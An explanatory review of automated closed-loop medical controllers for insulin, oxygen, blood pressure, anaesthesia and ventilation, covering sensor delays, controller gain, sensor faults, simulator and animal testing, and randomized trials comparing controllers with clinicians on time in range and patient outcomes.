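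Advance notice of a meal is risky because the pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered. Bequette and colleagues give a typical background rate of 1 unit an hour and say that a large meal might require 15 units within five minutes. If the wearer announces such a meal and is then called away before eating, stopping the background insulin for the next five hours offsets only 5 of the 15 units, so the wearer will still have to eat something.

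Engineers have tried to get advance notice of meals from other sources. The controller that Bequette and colleagues built uses survey data on when people usually eat, assumes a second meal is unlikely soon after a large one, and infers sleep from a movement sensor. *Feasibility of Early Meal Detection Based on Abdominal Sound* explores using gut sounds to detect meals. *A Deep Learning Framework for Automatic Meal Detection and Estimation* reports that a neural network that detected meals from glucose readings improved fully automatic control in simulation. Announcing meals still gave better control overall but did worse on low glucose, as one might expect, since insulin given early cannot be removed.

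### Oxygen acts within a minute or so

Inspired oxygen works far faster than insulin. *Reducing the time delay of oxygen transport to the neonate* (Tejkl, Kudrna and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements in newborns in which blood saturation began to respond a median of 22 seconds after a change in the oxygen setting and took about 39 seconds more to complete most of the change. The total ranged from about 15 to 145 seconds. Part of this delay comes from the baby's lungs and circulation, and the rest from the equipment. The skin sensor averages its signal over 2 to 16 seconds, and the new gas mixture takes 20 to 40 seconds to pass through the blender and tubing. Some controllers also wait between adjustments. One waits 30 seconds in its fast version and 180 seconds in its slow version.

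Advance notice helps only up to the length of the delay, so with oxygen, fifteen minutes' warning is no more useful than one. A wrong guess also does less harm, because the ventilator can turn the oxygen down again. A minute's warning can still matter when a premature baby stops breathing, but a nurse seldom gets that much either. Shortening the delay makes more sense, and Tejkl and colleagues did this with a valve that releases a burst of oxygen close to the baby's face. On a test bench with an artificial lung, the valve delivered a 10-point increase in oxygen 8 seconds sooner on average. It also raised the pressure in the tubing by a median of 3.9 centimetres of water, which triggered the ventilator's safety limit in a few tests at high settings.

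### Strong reactions, slow effects and unusual patients

Delay also limits how strongly a controller can safely react. The gain is the size of the correction for a given error. Imagine a blood pressure that has been 20 mmHg too high for some time, and a controller that makes one correction per round but works from the reading of the round before. If $e_t$ is the error in round $t$ and $g$ the gain, then

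$$e_{t+1} = e_t - g\,e_{t-1}$$

| Gain | Error in successive rounds (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20, 15, 10, 6, 4, 2 |
| 0.5 | 20, 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5 |
| 1 | 20, 0, −20, −20, 0, 20 |
| 1.2 | 20, −4, −28, −23, 10, 38 |

Without the delay, a gain of 1 would remove the whole error in one round and leave it at zero. With the delay, the first correction brings the pressure to the target, but the controller still uses the old reading of 20 and makes the same correction again. The pressure then swings up and down indefinitely, and the swings grow at any higher gain.

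The FDA warns of a related danger when engineers turn a clinical protocol into software. A study may have tested a table of dose changes that nurses applied once an hour, but a controller could apply the same table far more often. If the drug takes half an hour to work, a controller that makes the hourly dose change every five minutes will have made six changes before the first takes effect.

The patient's sensitivity to the drug multiplies the controller's gain. A gain of 0.5 can be right for the average patient, but in a patient who is twice as sensitive the effective gain is 1 and the pressure would never settle, which can be dangerous. In a patient half as sensitive, the effective gain is 0.25 and the correction is slow.

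Predictive controllers have this problem too, because their forecasts depend on an assumed sensitivity. A controller that assumes one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL will give 2 units when glucose is 80 mg/dL above target. Someone whose glucose falls by 60 per unit ends up 40 below target, and someone whose glucose falls by 20 per unit stays 40 above it. A designer can protect sensitive patients by making the controller cautious with everyone, but then resistant patients get too little treatment.

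The alternative is to let the controller adapt. *Diabetes Technology* describes a method called run-to-run control, which compares one day with the next and can learn when a person usually eats or at what time of day their insulin works less well. This method learns patterns that repeat, but much of what affects glucose varies from day to day. Bequette and colleagues tested their controller on 15 people in hotels, and the results varied widely even though everyone ate, exercised and slept at roughly the same times. One participant exercised at three in the afternoon on two successive days with a similar amount of insulin in the body. On the first day glucose fell so low that staff had to give carbohydrate, and on the second the exercise had almost no effect, so an average of the two would have been wrong for both days.

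A controller can also respond to an equipment fault as if the person's insulin needs had changed. If the tube under the skin starts to leak, glucose stays high despite repeated doses, much as it would if the person had become resistant to insulin. Many such faults do not trigger the pump's pressure alarm. A controller that responded by raising its estimate of the person's needs could overdose them once they changed the tube. A wearer who finds the dressing wet with insulin can tell immediately that the tube is leaking.

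### When the sensor is wrong

If the readings are wrong, rather than just late, feedback steers the patient to the wrong place. For example, a controller may adjust a drug infusion to hold the mean arterial pressure of a patient in shock at 65 mmHg. A transducer beside the bed measures the pressure through a fluid-filled line and must sit level with the heart. If someone raises the bed by 20 centimetres without moving the transducer, the weight of the extra fluid adds about 15 mmHg to the reading. The controller then cuts the drug until the screen shows 65 again, which leaves the true pressure at about 50, and a better algorithm using the same reading would only hold it there more steadily.

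Sriram and colleagues collected figures on how often arterial lines give false readings. In one group of heart and blood vessel surgery patients, 30.7% had an underdamped line, which exaggerates the peaks of the pressure wave, and the systolic reading was too high by 28.5 mmHg on average. These figures overstate the danger to their own controller, which uses the mean pressure, because damping distorts the mean much less than the peaks. An error in the transducer's height shifts both. Of 10,518 anaesthesia incidents that staff reported voluntarily between 2009 and 2023, 27 involved arterial pressure equipment. Six of these were due to transducer height, including a case of unrecognized low pressure and multiple organ failure. Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because staff can't report faults they don't notice.

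Pressure on a glucose sensor can cause two opposite dosing errors in one night. When a sleeper lies on the sensor for ten minutes or more, the reading drops, so the pump cuts the insulin and the real glucose rises. When the sleeper rolls off, the reading shoots up as if after a meal, and the pump may give far too much insulin. Software can catch most of these events because the reading falls faster than glucose in the body can. Bequette and colleagues report a detection rate of 88% over 1,125 nights at home, which means about one event in eight was missed. They do not give the number of false alarms, so the method is hard to judge.

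A steady error, like the one from the raised bed, is harder for software to find because the reading looks normal. Signs of the error may include a patient who looks much worse than expected for that reading, or who needs a surprisingly small dose to stay on target. Sriram and colleagues say that human operators are often the only safeguard against misplaced and miscalibrated lines, since they can notice an odd waveform or a patient whose condition doesn't fit the reading. That seems plausible, but they give no figures on how often operators notice.

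The FDA asks manufacturers to consider backup sensors, but a backup helps only if it doesn't share the first sensor's fault. Sriram and colleagues suggest a catheter with several measuring ports. This would reveal a port pressed against the artery wall, but if all the transducers hung on the same bracket, every port would give the same wrong reading after someone raised the bed. A cuff on the arm would avoid that error, though it can introduce others if it is the wrong size. Similarly, the light sensors that estimate blood oxygen can read wrongly on darker skin. A second light sensor may well repeat the mistake, whereas a blood sample would reveal it.

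### Tests on simulators and animals

Before an insulin controller treats anyone, engineers usually run it on a patient simulator, a set of equations that calculates how a virtual person responds to food and insulin. Bequette and colleagues began with a simulator that the FDA had approved only as a model of the population as a whole, but they were most interested in the extreme patients in whom the controller failed. They found the simulator useful for dealing with the FDA but of little help in fine-tuning the controller.

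Simulators for intensive care have had even less scrutiny. In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, FDA scientists (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the models that developers had used to design and test automatic control of blood pressure, breathing and anaesthesia. They found that few studies had seriously assessed whether the model was good enough for its purpose. Some compared the model with patient data but did not make clear whether the same data had been used to fit it. Many used the same model to design the controller and to evaluate it. Such a test can miss model error almost entirely, because the virtual patient behaves just as the designer assumed.

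Simulation is still the best way to test a controller quickly on many patients and in dangerous situations. Sriram and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated treatments in 23 minutes. Just under five simulated minutes after the controller started, 95% of the runs were within 5 mmHg of the target. They then connected real equipment to a bag of saline, in which adding fluid raises the pressure instantly. After first coming within 5 mmHg of the target, the pressure stayed in that range 91% of the time.

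In one anaesthetized pig, the controller lowered the blood pressure with clevidipine, a drug that wears off within minutes, and kept it within 5 mmHg of the target for 94% of the time after reaching it. In another, it had to raise the pressure with norepinephrine, and the figure was only 57%. Surgeons in training were removing this second pig's spleen, both kidneys and part of its liver at the time. Sriram and colleagues think it was probably in shock from blood loss, for which the right treatment is a transfusion. Anyone watching the operation could see the blood loss, but the controller measured only blood pressure and could change only the rate of norepinephrine, so better tuning would not have replaced the blood.

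The team tested two animals and changed the settings between trials, so these percentages are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in patients. The clevidipine pig also started with normal blood pressure, so its trial did not test whether the controller can treat dangerously high pressure. Sriram and colleagues have not yet compared the controller with a person doing the same job.

An earlier experiment tried to automate much more. In *Fully automated life support* (2018), Klingert, Peter and colleagues kept three healthy pigs under anaesthesia for 72 hours each while five automatic systems managed fluids, exhaled carbon dioxide, glucose, calcium and blood acidity. Nobody changed the systems' settings by hand. Carbon dioxide and glucose were in the normal range in 98% of measurements, acidity in 89% and calcium in 73%. Klingert and colleagues attribute some of the lapses to slow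 measurement, since blood samples came only every two hours while the ventilator measured carbon dioxide continuously.

The glucose result is weaker support for automation than Klingert and colleagues suggest. They compare their 98% with an average of 71% in studies of insulin controllers, but their system could only give the pigs sugar. If glucose went too high, a healthy pancreas brought it down, and a person with type 1 diabetes doesn't have one.

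The same pigs are an example of how an unannounced event can drive treatment. Staff turned them on a fixed schedule, with eight hours on each side and four on the back in between, but the fluid controller didn't have this schedule. It estimated the need for fluid from how much the blood pressure changed when the ventilator briefly raised the pressure in the lungs. This test gave high values when the pigs lay on their backs, so the controller gave more fluid, whereas on their sides they mostly needed none. The position may have changed how much fluid they needed, or it may only have distorted the test.

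For use in patients, Sriram and colleagues propose that a human take over if there is an outright failure, such as a loss of power or a component warning, or if the system fails to reach the programmed blood pressure, whether because of the patient or the equipment. Until someone arrives, the pump could fall back on a fixed rate within preset limits and sound a loud alarm. Neither condition would catch the patient on the raised bed, whose reading is exactly on target. An alert for unexpected drug doses, which they also recommend, might catch this case if the device could predict the right dose well enough. The bleeding pig would have met the second condition, but a person who took over and only turned up the norepinephrine would have done no better than the controller.

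## Trials of controllers against people at holding a set target

Researchers have run randomized trials of controllers against people in anaesthesia, oxygen therapy, blood pressure and diabetes. In most of them, the clinician and the controller work to the same target and are compared by time in range. Such trials test how well each side holds the target, not whether the target is right. Controllers usually do better, often by a wide margin. Much of that margin seems to come from how seldom busy staff can adjust a treatment, rather than how well they judge it.

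### Depth of anaesthesia

Too little anaesthetic can let a patient move or wake during surgery, and too much can destabilize the circulation. Many closed-loop systems use the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Lower numbers mean deeper anaesthesia, and the usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. The controller usually adjusts propofol, the drug that keeps the patient unconscious.

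*Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Felippe and colleagues that pooled the results of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Automated systems increased the time within 10 units of the target by 17.6% compared with clinicians who adjusted the drug by hand. Patients under automated control spent less time below 40, where anaesthesia is too deep, and about the same time above 60. Both groups received about the same amount of propofol, so the controllers probably timed the drug better.

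The gain was smaller in *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (Hua, Du and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 119 children aged one to six. The bispectral index stayed between 40 and 60 for 79.9% of the time with the controller and 73.6% with an anaesthetist. The controller cut the time at too light a level of anaesthesia from 10.1% to 5.3%, but made no difference to the time at too deep a level.

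Nagata and colleagues, a Japanese team, automated three drugs together: propofol, the short-acting opioid remifentanil, and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. They ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Hua and colleagues report that patients had adequate unconsciousness, pain control and muscle relaxation for 87.2% of the time with the system and 65.2% with an anaesthetist. According to Huang (2023), in *Summary of "Safety and efficacy of an automated anesthesia delivery system"*, the system adjusted propofol to the BIS and rocuronium to the muscles' response to nerve stimulation. It dosed remifentanil from a calculation of how the drug moves through the body, without measuring the patient's response, so this part was automatic but not a closed loop.

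### Oxygen

Some of the widest gaps between controllers and people are in oxygen therapy. In *Automated oxygen control with O2matic® during admission with exacerbation of COPD*, Hansen, Hove and colleagues (2018) studied 19 hospital patients whose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) had suddenly worsened. Such patients usually have a target oxygen saturation of 88 to 92%, because too much oxygen can lead to a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. In this crossover trial, each patient had four hours with the controller and four hours with nurses adjusting the oxygen, in random order. Saturation was in range for 85.1% of the time with the controller and 46.6% with the nurses. It was below 85% for 1.3% of the time with the controller (about 3 minutes of the four hours) and 17.9% with the nurses (about 43 minutes).

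The controller that did this is simple. Every second, it averages the last 15 seconds of readings and changes the oxygen flow in proportion to the distance from the target. It has no model of the patient's lungs and doesn't learn.

*Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen* (Sandal, Ceylan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar trial in 23 children breathing a fast stream of oxygen-enriched air through the nose. The attending physician chose a target saturation range for each child, and both the controller and the staff worked to it for two hours. The children spent a median of 91.3% of the time in range with the controller and 63.0% with the staff. Most of the difference was time with slightly too much oxygen. Saturation hardly ever fell below 88% with either.

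The gap was much narrower in adult intensive care. *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients* (Roca, Caritg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in 45 patients in Barcelona, most of them with COVID-19 pneumonia. Patients spent a median of 96.5% of the time in range with the controller and 89.0% with the staff.

### Blood pressure and glucose

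Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials with 176 patients in which either a controller or the staff adjusted the dose. The controllers kept blood pressure in its target range for 34 percentage points more of the time than the staff did, and patients spent 18 percentage points less of the time with low pressure.

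The trials behind this average differed greatly. They used different controllers and different targets, such as 65 to 75 mmHg after heart surgery and 80 to 90 mmHg after major abdominal surgery. Most observed each patient for only a few hours. In one trial the automated group also had automatic fluid management, so the result can't be attributed to the vasopressor controller alone. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no clear difference in major complications, but the trials were so small that the true effect could be anything from an 85% reduction to more than a tripling. They also cite a larger meta-analysis by Chiou and colleagues, with eight trials and 640 patients, which reached similar conclusions about blood pressure control. Many of those patients were women having caesarean sections, whose pressure falls because of the spinal anaesthetic.

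Trials of insulin delivery last for weeks. Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues (2021), in *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, studied 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, who also needed dialysis for kidney failure. Each spent 20 days with a fully closed loop and 20 days on their ordinary insulin therapy. Glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with the closed loop and 37.7% without it. In the more usual range of 70 to 180, the figures were 57.1% and 42.5%. (Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, mistakenly give the first pair of figures for the wider range.)

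A second trial, *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023), studied another 26 adults over two eight-week periods. According to Kitsios and Trakatelli, participants spent 66.3% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL with the closed loop and 32.3% with ordinary therapy. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people, some on fully closed loops and others on hybrid ones, and found that time in that range rose by an average of 22 percentage points. Time with low glucose did not change. People in the automated groups were 61% more likely to have an adverse event, although the difference in serious events was not statistically significant. Some adverse events come from the equipment, such as the two skin reactions and the failed infusion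 set in the dialysis trial.

### Why frequent adjustment matters so much

Infrequent adjustment alone can leave a patient outside the target range, as an invented example shows. Suppose the target range for oxygen saturation is 88 to 92%, a patient's saturation drifts from the middle of that range by 1 percentage point every 10 minutes, and a nurse returns it exactly to the middle at each visit. The saturation then leaves the range 20 minutes after every visit and stays outside until the next one.

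| Time between visits | Time in range, target 88–92% | Time in range, target 86–94% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 33% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 17% | 33% |

If the oxygen acted at once, a controller that removed only half the error each minute would keep the saturation within 0.2 points of the middle of the target range. Each correction would be worse than the nurse's, but the saturation would stay in range 100% of the time, compared with 33% when the nurse came every hour. The benefit of correcting more often grows as the target range narrows.

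The controllers made changes much more often than people did. In the trial by Hua and colleagues, the controller changed the propofol setting about 21 times an hour and the anaesthetists about 5 times. Staff in the children's oxygen trial made a median of one change every two hours, and those in Barcelona one every five hours. A person could perhaps make changes as often as the controller for a few minutes, but hardly for a whole shift.

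Controllers are also more consistent from one patient to the next. In Barcelona, a quarter of the patients spent less than 77.4% of the time in range when staff adjusted the oxygen. With the controller, the cutoff for the lowest quarter was 93.5%. In both fully closed-loop insulin trials, results also varied much less from person to person with automation than without it. Most of an average gain may therefore come from the patients who do worst under ordinary care.

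Frequent adjustment matters less with insulin because insulin acts slowly. On the first day of the dialysis trial, the closed loop kept glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL only about 36% of the time, no better than ordinary therapy. This rose to above 60% by the end of the 20 days, as the controller adapted to each person. Total daily insulin was similar with the closed loop and with ordinary therapy, so the improvement over ordinary therapy probably came from better timing. In the second trial, the controller gave more insulin, a median of 0.90 units per kilogram of body weight a day against 0.71 with ordinary therapy. Some of its advantage there presumably came from the participants' usual doses being too low, which a doctor could have corrected without a controller.

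### Many more adjustments without a clear gain

In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) compared automatic with manual dosing of remifentanil in 52 patients having surgery for burns. Their program used the Analgesia Nociception Index, which uses small variations in heart rate to estimate how strongly an anaesthetized body is reacting to painful stimulation. The index was between 50 and 70 for a median of 46% of the time in both groups, even though the program changed the infusion rate 57 times in a typical operation and the anaesthetists changed it 7 times.

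The anaesthetists had unusually good conditions for manual control. They watched the same index continuously and followed written rules for when to change the dose and by how much. Their pump was also partly automatic: they set a target drug concentration and the pump calculated the flow needed to reach it, so one change to the target could lead to many changes in flow.

The score did not quite match the program's target range of 50 to 75 either. An index reading of 72 was within that range but counted as a miss. The program's safety rules also took priority over the target. They reduced the remifentanil when systolic blood pressure was falling below 100 mmHg and stopped it below 80, whatever the index.

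Hureau and colleagues still consider the trial a success, because the automatic group received 18% less remifentanil (the main outcome) and had shorter episodes of abnormal heart rate or blood pressure. Both results are weaker than they look. The two groups started the drug in different ways, which may account for some of the difference in dose, and Hureau and colleagues suspect that the reduction is too small to matter clinically. The median total length of the abnormal episodes was 2 minutes in the automatic group and 10.5 in the other, but these figures include only the patients who had an episode, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the other.

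### How busy the person was

A trial can separate judgement from attention only if it includes a person who has nothing else to do. In *Automatic Control of the Inspired Oxygen Fraction in Preterm Infants*, Urschitz and colleagues (2004) compared routine nursing, a controller, and a person who did nothing but adjust the oxygen, in twelve premature babies. The median time in range was 81.7% with routine nursing, 90.5% with the controller and 91.0% with the dedicated person, so full attention was enough to close the gap between routine nursing and the controller.

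van Zanten, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance in oxygen saturation targeting in preterm infants*, add details from the full paper. Each method ran for only 90 minutes, and a separate group of 12 babies had given a similar result: 79.7% with routine nursing, 82.1% with the controller and 85.8% with the dedicated person. In the main group, episodes of low oxygen lasted about 12 seconds with the controller and 16 with the dedicated person, so the controller may have reacted slightly faster. With so few babies, the trial can't show that a controller and an attentive person are equal, but it is good evidence that routine nursing understates what a person can do.

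Workload also seems to matter outside trials. van Zanten and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which babies spent 48% of the time with too much oxygen when their nurse had one patient, 71% with two and 82% with three. Hospitals don't assign nurses at random, so differences between the babies may explain part of this. Roca and colleagues make a similar comparison across trials. Staff kept adults in range for 51% of the time in an emergency department, 71% on ordinary wards and 89% in Roca and colleagues' own intensive care unit, where each nurse had fewer patients. Controllers increased the time in range by about 30, 25 and 7.5 percentage points in the same three trials.

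Some trials also gave the person less information than the controller had. In the COPD trial, the device did not display the saturation during the manual hours, so nurses had to fetch another oximeter. They checked at intervals that depended on how ill the patient was. In both fully closed-loop insulin trials, people on ordinary therapy wore a sensor that recorded their glucose without showing it to them.

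| Trial | Treatment | Person's access to the readings | Time in range by hand | Time in range with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hureau and colleagues | Remifentanil, burn surgery | Continuous | 46% | 46% |
| Hua and colleagues | Propofol, young children | Continuous | 73.6% | 79.9% |
| Roca and colleagues | Oxygen, adults in intensive care | Continuous | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Sandal and colleagues | Oxygen, children in intensive care | Continuous | 63.0% | 91.3% |
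| Boughton and colleagues | Insulin, adults on dialysis | Hidden sensor | 37.7% | 52.8% |
| Daly and colleagues | Insulin, adults with type 2 diabetes | Hidden sensor | 32.3% | 66.3% |
| Hansen and colleagues | Oxygen, adults with COPD | Occasional checks | 46.6% | 85.1% |

The gains are generally larger where the person could not see the readings, though the children's oxygen trial is a clear exception and the trials differ in many other ways. Because the sensor readings were hidden in the insulin trials, those trials can't show how much of the benefit comes from the controller. They can still show whether patients do better with a sensor, pump and controller together than with their present treatment, which may be what a health service wants to know. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a smaller trial that comes closer to isolating the controller's effect. The 17 participants were already on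 pumps and could see their sensor readings throughout, and a hybrid closed loop raised their time in range from 61% to 76%.

A nurse may not be aiming at the official target. van Zanten and colleagues cite a survey of neonatal intensive care units in which only 37% of nurses at units with a saturation policy could correctly state its limits. A controller always has the exact limits. Where this explains the controller's better score, a card on the incubator listing the limits might achieve some of the same gain.

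### What the score counts

Time in range favours the controller, as similar surrogates tend to. The sensor that guides the controller usually also measures time in range, so a sensor error doesn't lower the controller's score. In the COPD trial, however, the nurses used a different oximeter from the one that produced the score. If the two disagreed by 2 points, a nurse who held the saturation at 91% on one could have been outside the range on the other. Hansen and colleagues don't report how well the oximeters agreed, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

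The score also penalizes readings that are too high and too low equally, although clinicians often consider one worse than the other. Sandal and colleagues cite research showing that doctors work harder to prevent too little oxygen than too much, and the staff in their trial erred mostly on the high side. Like the wearer who lets glucose rise before a bicycle ride, the staff may lose points for deliberate caution, whether or not it is wise.

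A controller that treats readings above and below the target as equally bad can increase the time in range while making the more feared error more common. In a trial that van Zanten and colleagues summarize, 32 premature babies each had 24 hours of automatic control and 24 hours of manual control. The controller raised the time in range from 32% to 40% and cut the time with too much oxygen from 43% to 28%, but the time with too little rose from 23% to 32%. Whether those babies were better off depends on how harmful each error is, which time in range doesn't measure. *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*, a meta-analysis, found that automation reduced the time above the target range by about 7 percentage points across 13 trials, though the results varied widely.

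Even the choice of target can change the score. In the dialysis trial, people whose closed loop had a higher glucose target spent less time in the range the researchers scored. A doctor who chose a higher target to protect a frail patient would have made the controller look worse.

### Blinding, supervision and the choice of patients

Staff who adjust a treatment by hand know that they are doing so. This knowledge can't distort the measurements, because machines record them, but it can change how staff behave. Nurses who know that researchers are comparing them with a machine may try harder, which would make the controller's advantage look smaller. Staff who believe in the machine might try less hard, which would make its advantage look larger. Hansen and colleagues had helped to develop the device they tested, and the maker of the controller in the children's oxygen trial employed some of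 that trial's authors. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong, but independent teams should repeat the trials.

Blinding is easier when the comparison is with a fixed dose. In *Effect of Automated Oxygen Titration during Walking on Dyspnea and Endurance*, a double-blind trial, 33 people with COPD walked about twice as long with automatic oxygen as with their usual constant flow. The result strongly supports adjusting the dose, but the trial did not compare automatic with manual adjustment. Evidence for home use is still limited. Kadariya, Niraula and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring*, found only three studies of automatic oxygen delivery relevant to long-term therapy, including the 19-patient COPD trial.

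In nearly all the hospital trials, clinicians were also looking after the patients in the automated group. In the trial of young children, anaesthetists adjusted remifentanil by hand while the controller adjusted propofol. During the burn operations, anaesthetists interrupted the automatic mode in 9 of 26 patients to give an extra dose, and an engineer stood by in case the software failed. In Barcelona, staff could override the controller at any time but did so only once, after a sensor had slipped. These trials therefore tested controllers working together with staff, who had far more to do in some trials than in others.

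That help can also fail. In the COPD trial, one device lost its power supply and staff ignored the alarms. The battery ran out two hours later, and the oxygen stopped. The patient needed little oxygen and came to no harm.

Most of the trials left out the patients most likely to need a person's judgement. Sandal and colleagues included only children they did not expect to need a different kind of breathing support within five hours. Roca and colleagues excluded patients with unstable circulation or a high risk of needing a breathing tube, and Hua and colleagues chose fairly healthy children having planned operations. These choices are sensible for the first tests of a device, but they remove many of the bleeds, collapses and sudden changes of plan that a clinician can see but a controller can't detect. The trials therefore mostly tested ordinary decisions, where overriding the controller has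 little benefit.

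## Trials that measured patients' outcomes, and what happens when the right target is uncertain

Holding a measurement closer to its target is useful only if patients live longer, recover sooner or have fewer complications. Most trials comparing automatic controllers with staff were too small and too short to show such benefits. In early 2026 two much larger trials reported results, one on ventilation in adults and one on oxygen in extremely premature babies. In both, patients did about as well without automatic control as with it.

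### Automatic ventilation in 1,201 adults

The ventilation trial, ACTiVE, tested the automated ventilator mode IntelliVent-ASV. Sinnige and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days*, analysed 1,201 adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The patients had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and seemed likely to need it for at least a day. The trial randomly assigned them to the automated mode or to manual adjustment by staff.

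Staff still made several decisions for patients in the automated group. The table combines the trial protocol, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality* (Botta, Tsonas and colleagues, 2022), with *ACTiVE*, a review on The Bottom Line, a website about intensive care research.

| Decision | Automated group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Target ranges for oxygen and carbon dioxide | Staff chose the type of patient and could change the default ranges | Staff, under a protocol that set oxygen saturation at 92–96% |
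| Size and rate of breaths | Ventilator | Staff, with 6–8 ml per breath for each kilogram of predicted weight |
| Oxygen and the pressure between breaths | Ventilator, but staff set the pressure in brain injury and chronically high carbon dioxide | Staff |
| Reducing support as the patient recovers | Ventilator | Staff, who checked at least three times a day |
| Testing whether the patient can breathe alone | Ventilator or staff | Staff |
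| Removing the breathing tube | Staff | Staff |

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the days out of the first 28 when the patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as zero. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. By day 28, 37.2% of the automated group and 36.5% of the manual group had died. Survivors spent a median of 3.3 days on the ventilator with automation and 2.6 without, and the plausible range for that difference was 0 to 1.4 extra days with automation.

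Automation did improve the score for quality of ventilation, which measured how much of the time breaths stayed within limits thought to protect the lungs. But the investigators chose those limits themselves and had enough data to calculate the score for only 13% of patients, about 156 people. Dangerously low blood oxygen was also less common with automation (16.0% against 21.1%), as were rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%). Neither difference was statistically significant after Sinnige and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

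Better ventilator settings probably couldn't have saved many of these patients. About half were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, so their survival depended largely on damage already done. A speaker quoted in ATS Conference News' *Second Clinical Year in Review Session Tackles High-Yield Research* (2026) noted that only 32% of the automated group had needed the breathing tube for respiratory failure. The main outcome also depended on when the tube came out, which staff decided in both groups.

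### When the staff have the controller's instructions

The manual group in ACTiVE had unusually good care. Its protocol specified how large the breaths should be, what oxygen saturation to aim for and how often to check whether the patient needed less support. Staff working by hand therefore had much of the knowledge that designers had built into the controller. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might do more good in hospitals with fewer staff or less expertise. This is plausible, but ACTiVE did not test it.

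Older trials of weaning, the gradual withdrawal of the ventilator, show that written instructions can improve outcomes without a controller. In *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients* (Ely, Baker and colleagues, 1996), staff screened patients every day, tested whether the suitable ones could breathe on their own, and told the physician when a patient passed. These patients came off the ventilator sooner and had fewer complications than patients under usual care.

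Ten years later, *A multicenter randomized trial of computer-driven protocolized weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Lellouche, Mancebo and colleagues, 2006) compared an automated weaning system with physicians' usual practice. The system shortened the median stay in intensive care from 15.5 days to 12. But staff in the usual-care group did only about half of the recommended breathing tests, so some of the system's advantage may have come simply from doing the tests.

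The pooled evidence is less clear. In *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2015) reviewed 21 trials with 1,676 patients and found that automation shortened weaning by about 30%. This percentage showed no clear difference between trials whose control group had a protocol and those whose control group did not. In hours, however, automation saved about 30 compared with usual care and had no detectable benefit compared with a protocol. The 30-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 61 hours. The classification of trials is also doubtful, because Rose and colleagues count the Lellouche trial among those with a protocol, although its staff followed only half of an important part of that protocol.

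In *Smart Care™ versus respiratory physiotherapy–driven manual weaning for critically ill adult patients*, Taniguchi, Victor and colleagues (2015) randomized 70 patients at a hospital in São Paulo who were nearly ready to breathe on their own. Weaning took a median of 60 minutes when physiotherapists ran the hospital's protocol and 110 minutes with the automated system. The physiotherapists removed the breathing tube at a higher level of ventilator support, whereas the system usually reduced the support further first. Taniguchi and colleagues credit the physiotherapists' attention to individual patients, but more patients in the automated group had unrelated complications that delayed removal of the tube. The 50-minute difference is also small compared with the three or four days that these patients spent on the ventilator.

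These trials suggest that a controller helps most where staff know what to do but don't do it reliably. If staff already follow the same rules as the controller, it can still save them work, though ACTiVE did not measure how much.

### Automatic oxygen for extremely premature babies

Controllers usually keep premature babies' oxygen saturation in range for longer than nurses do. But Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, found that none of the trials it examined had measured deaths in hospital.

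*Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes in 1,082 babies born between 23 and just under 28 weeks of pregnancy. The trial, registered as NCT03168516, took place in 32 units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Half the babies had only routine manual control of their oxygen, and the other half had automatic control as well. The main outcome was death or any of three serious complications: a severe bowel disease, chronic lung disease or severe damage to the retina. It occurred in 39% of babies with the controller and 41% of those without it, and 9% of babies died in each group.

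The trial stopped early because recruitment was too slow, so it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm. If the true rate under manual control is 41%, the results are compatible with a rate of about 31% to 47% with the controller. Each of the three complications was slightly less common with the controller, but chance could explain the differences.

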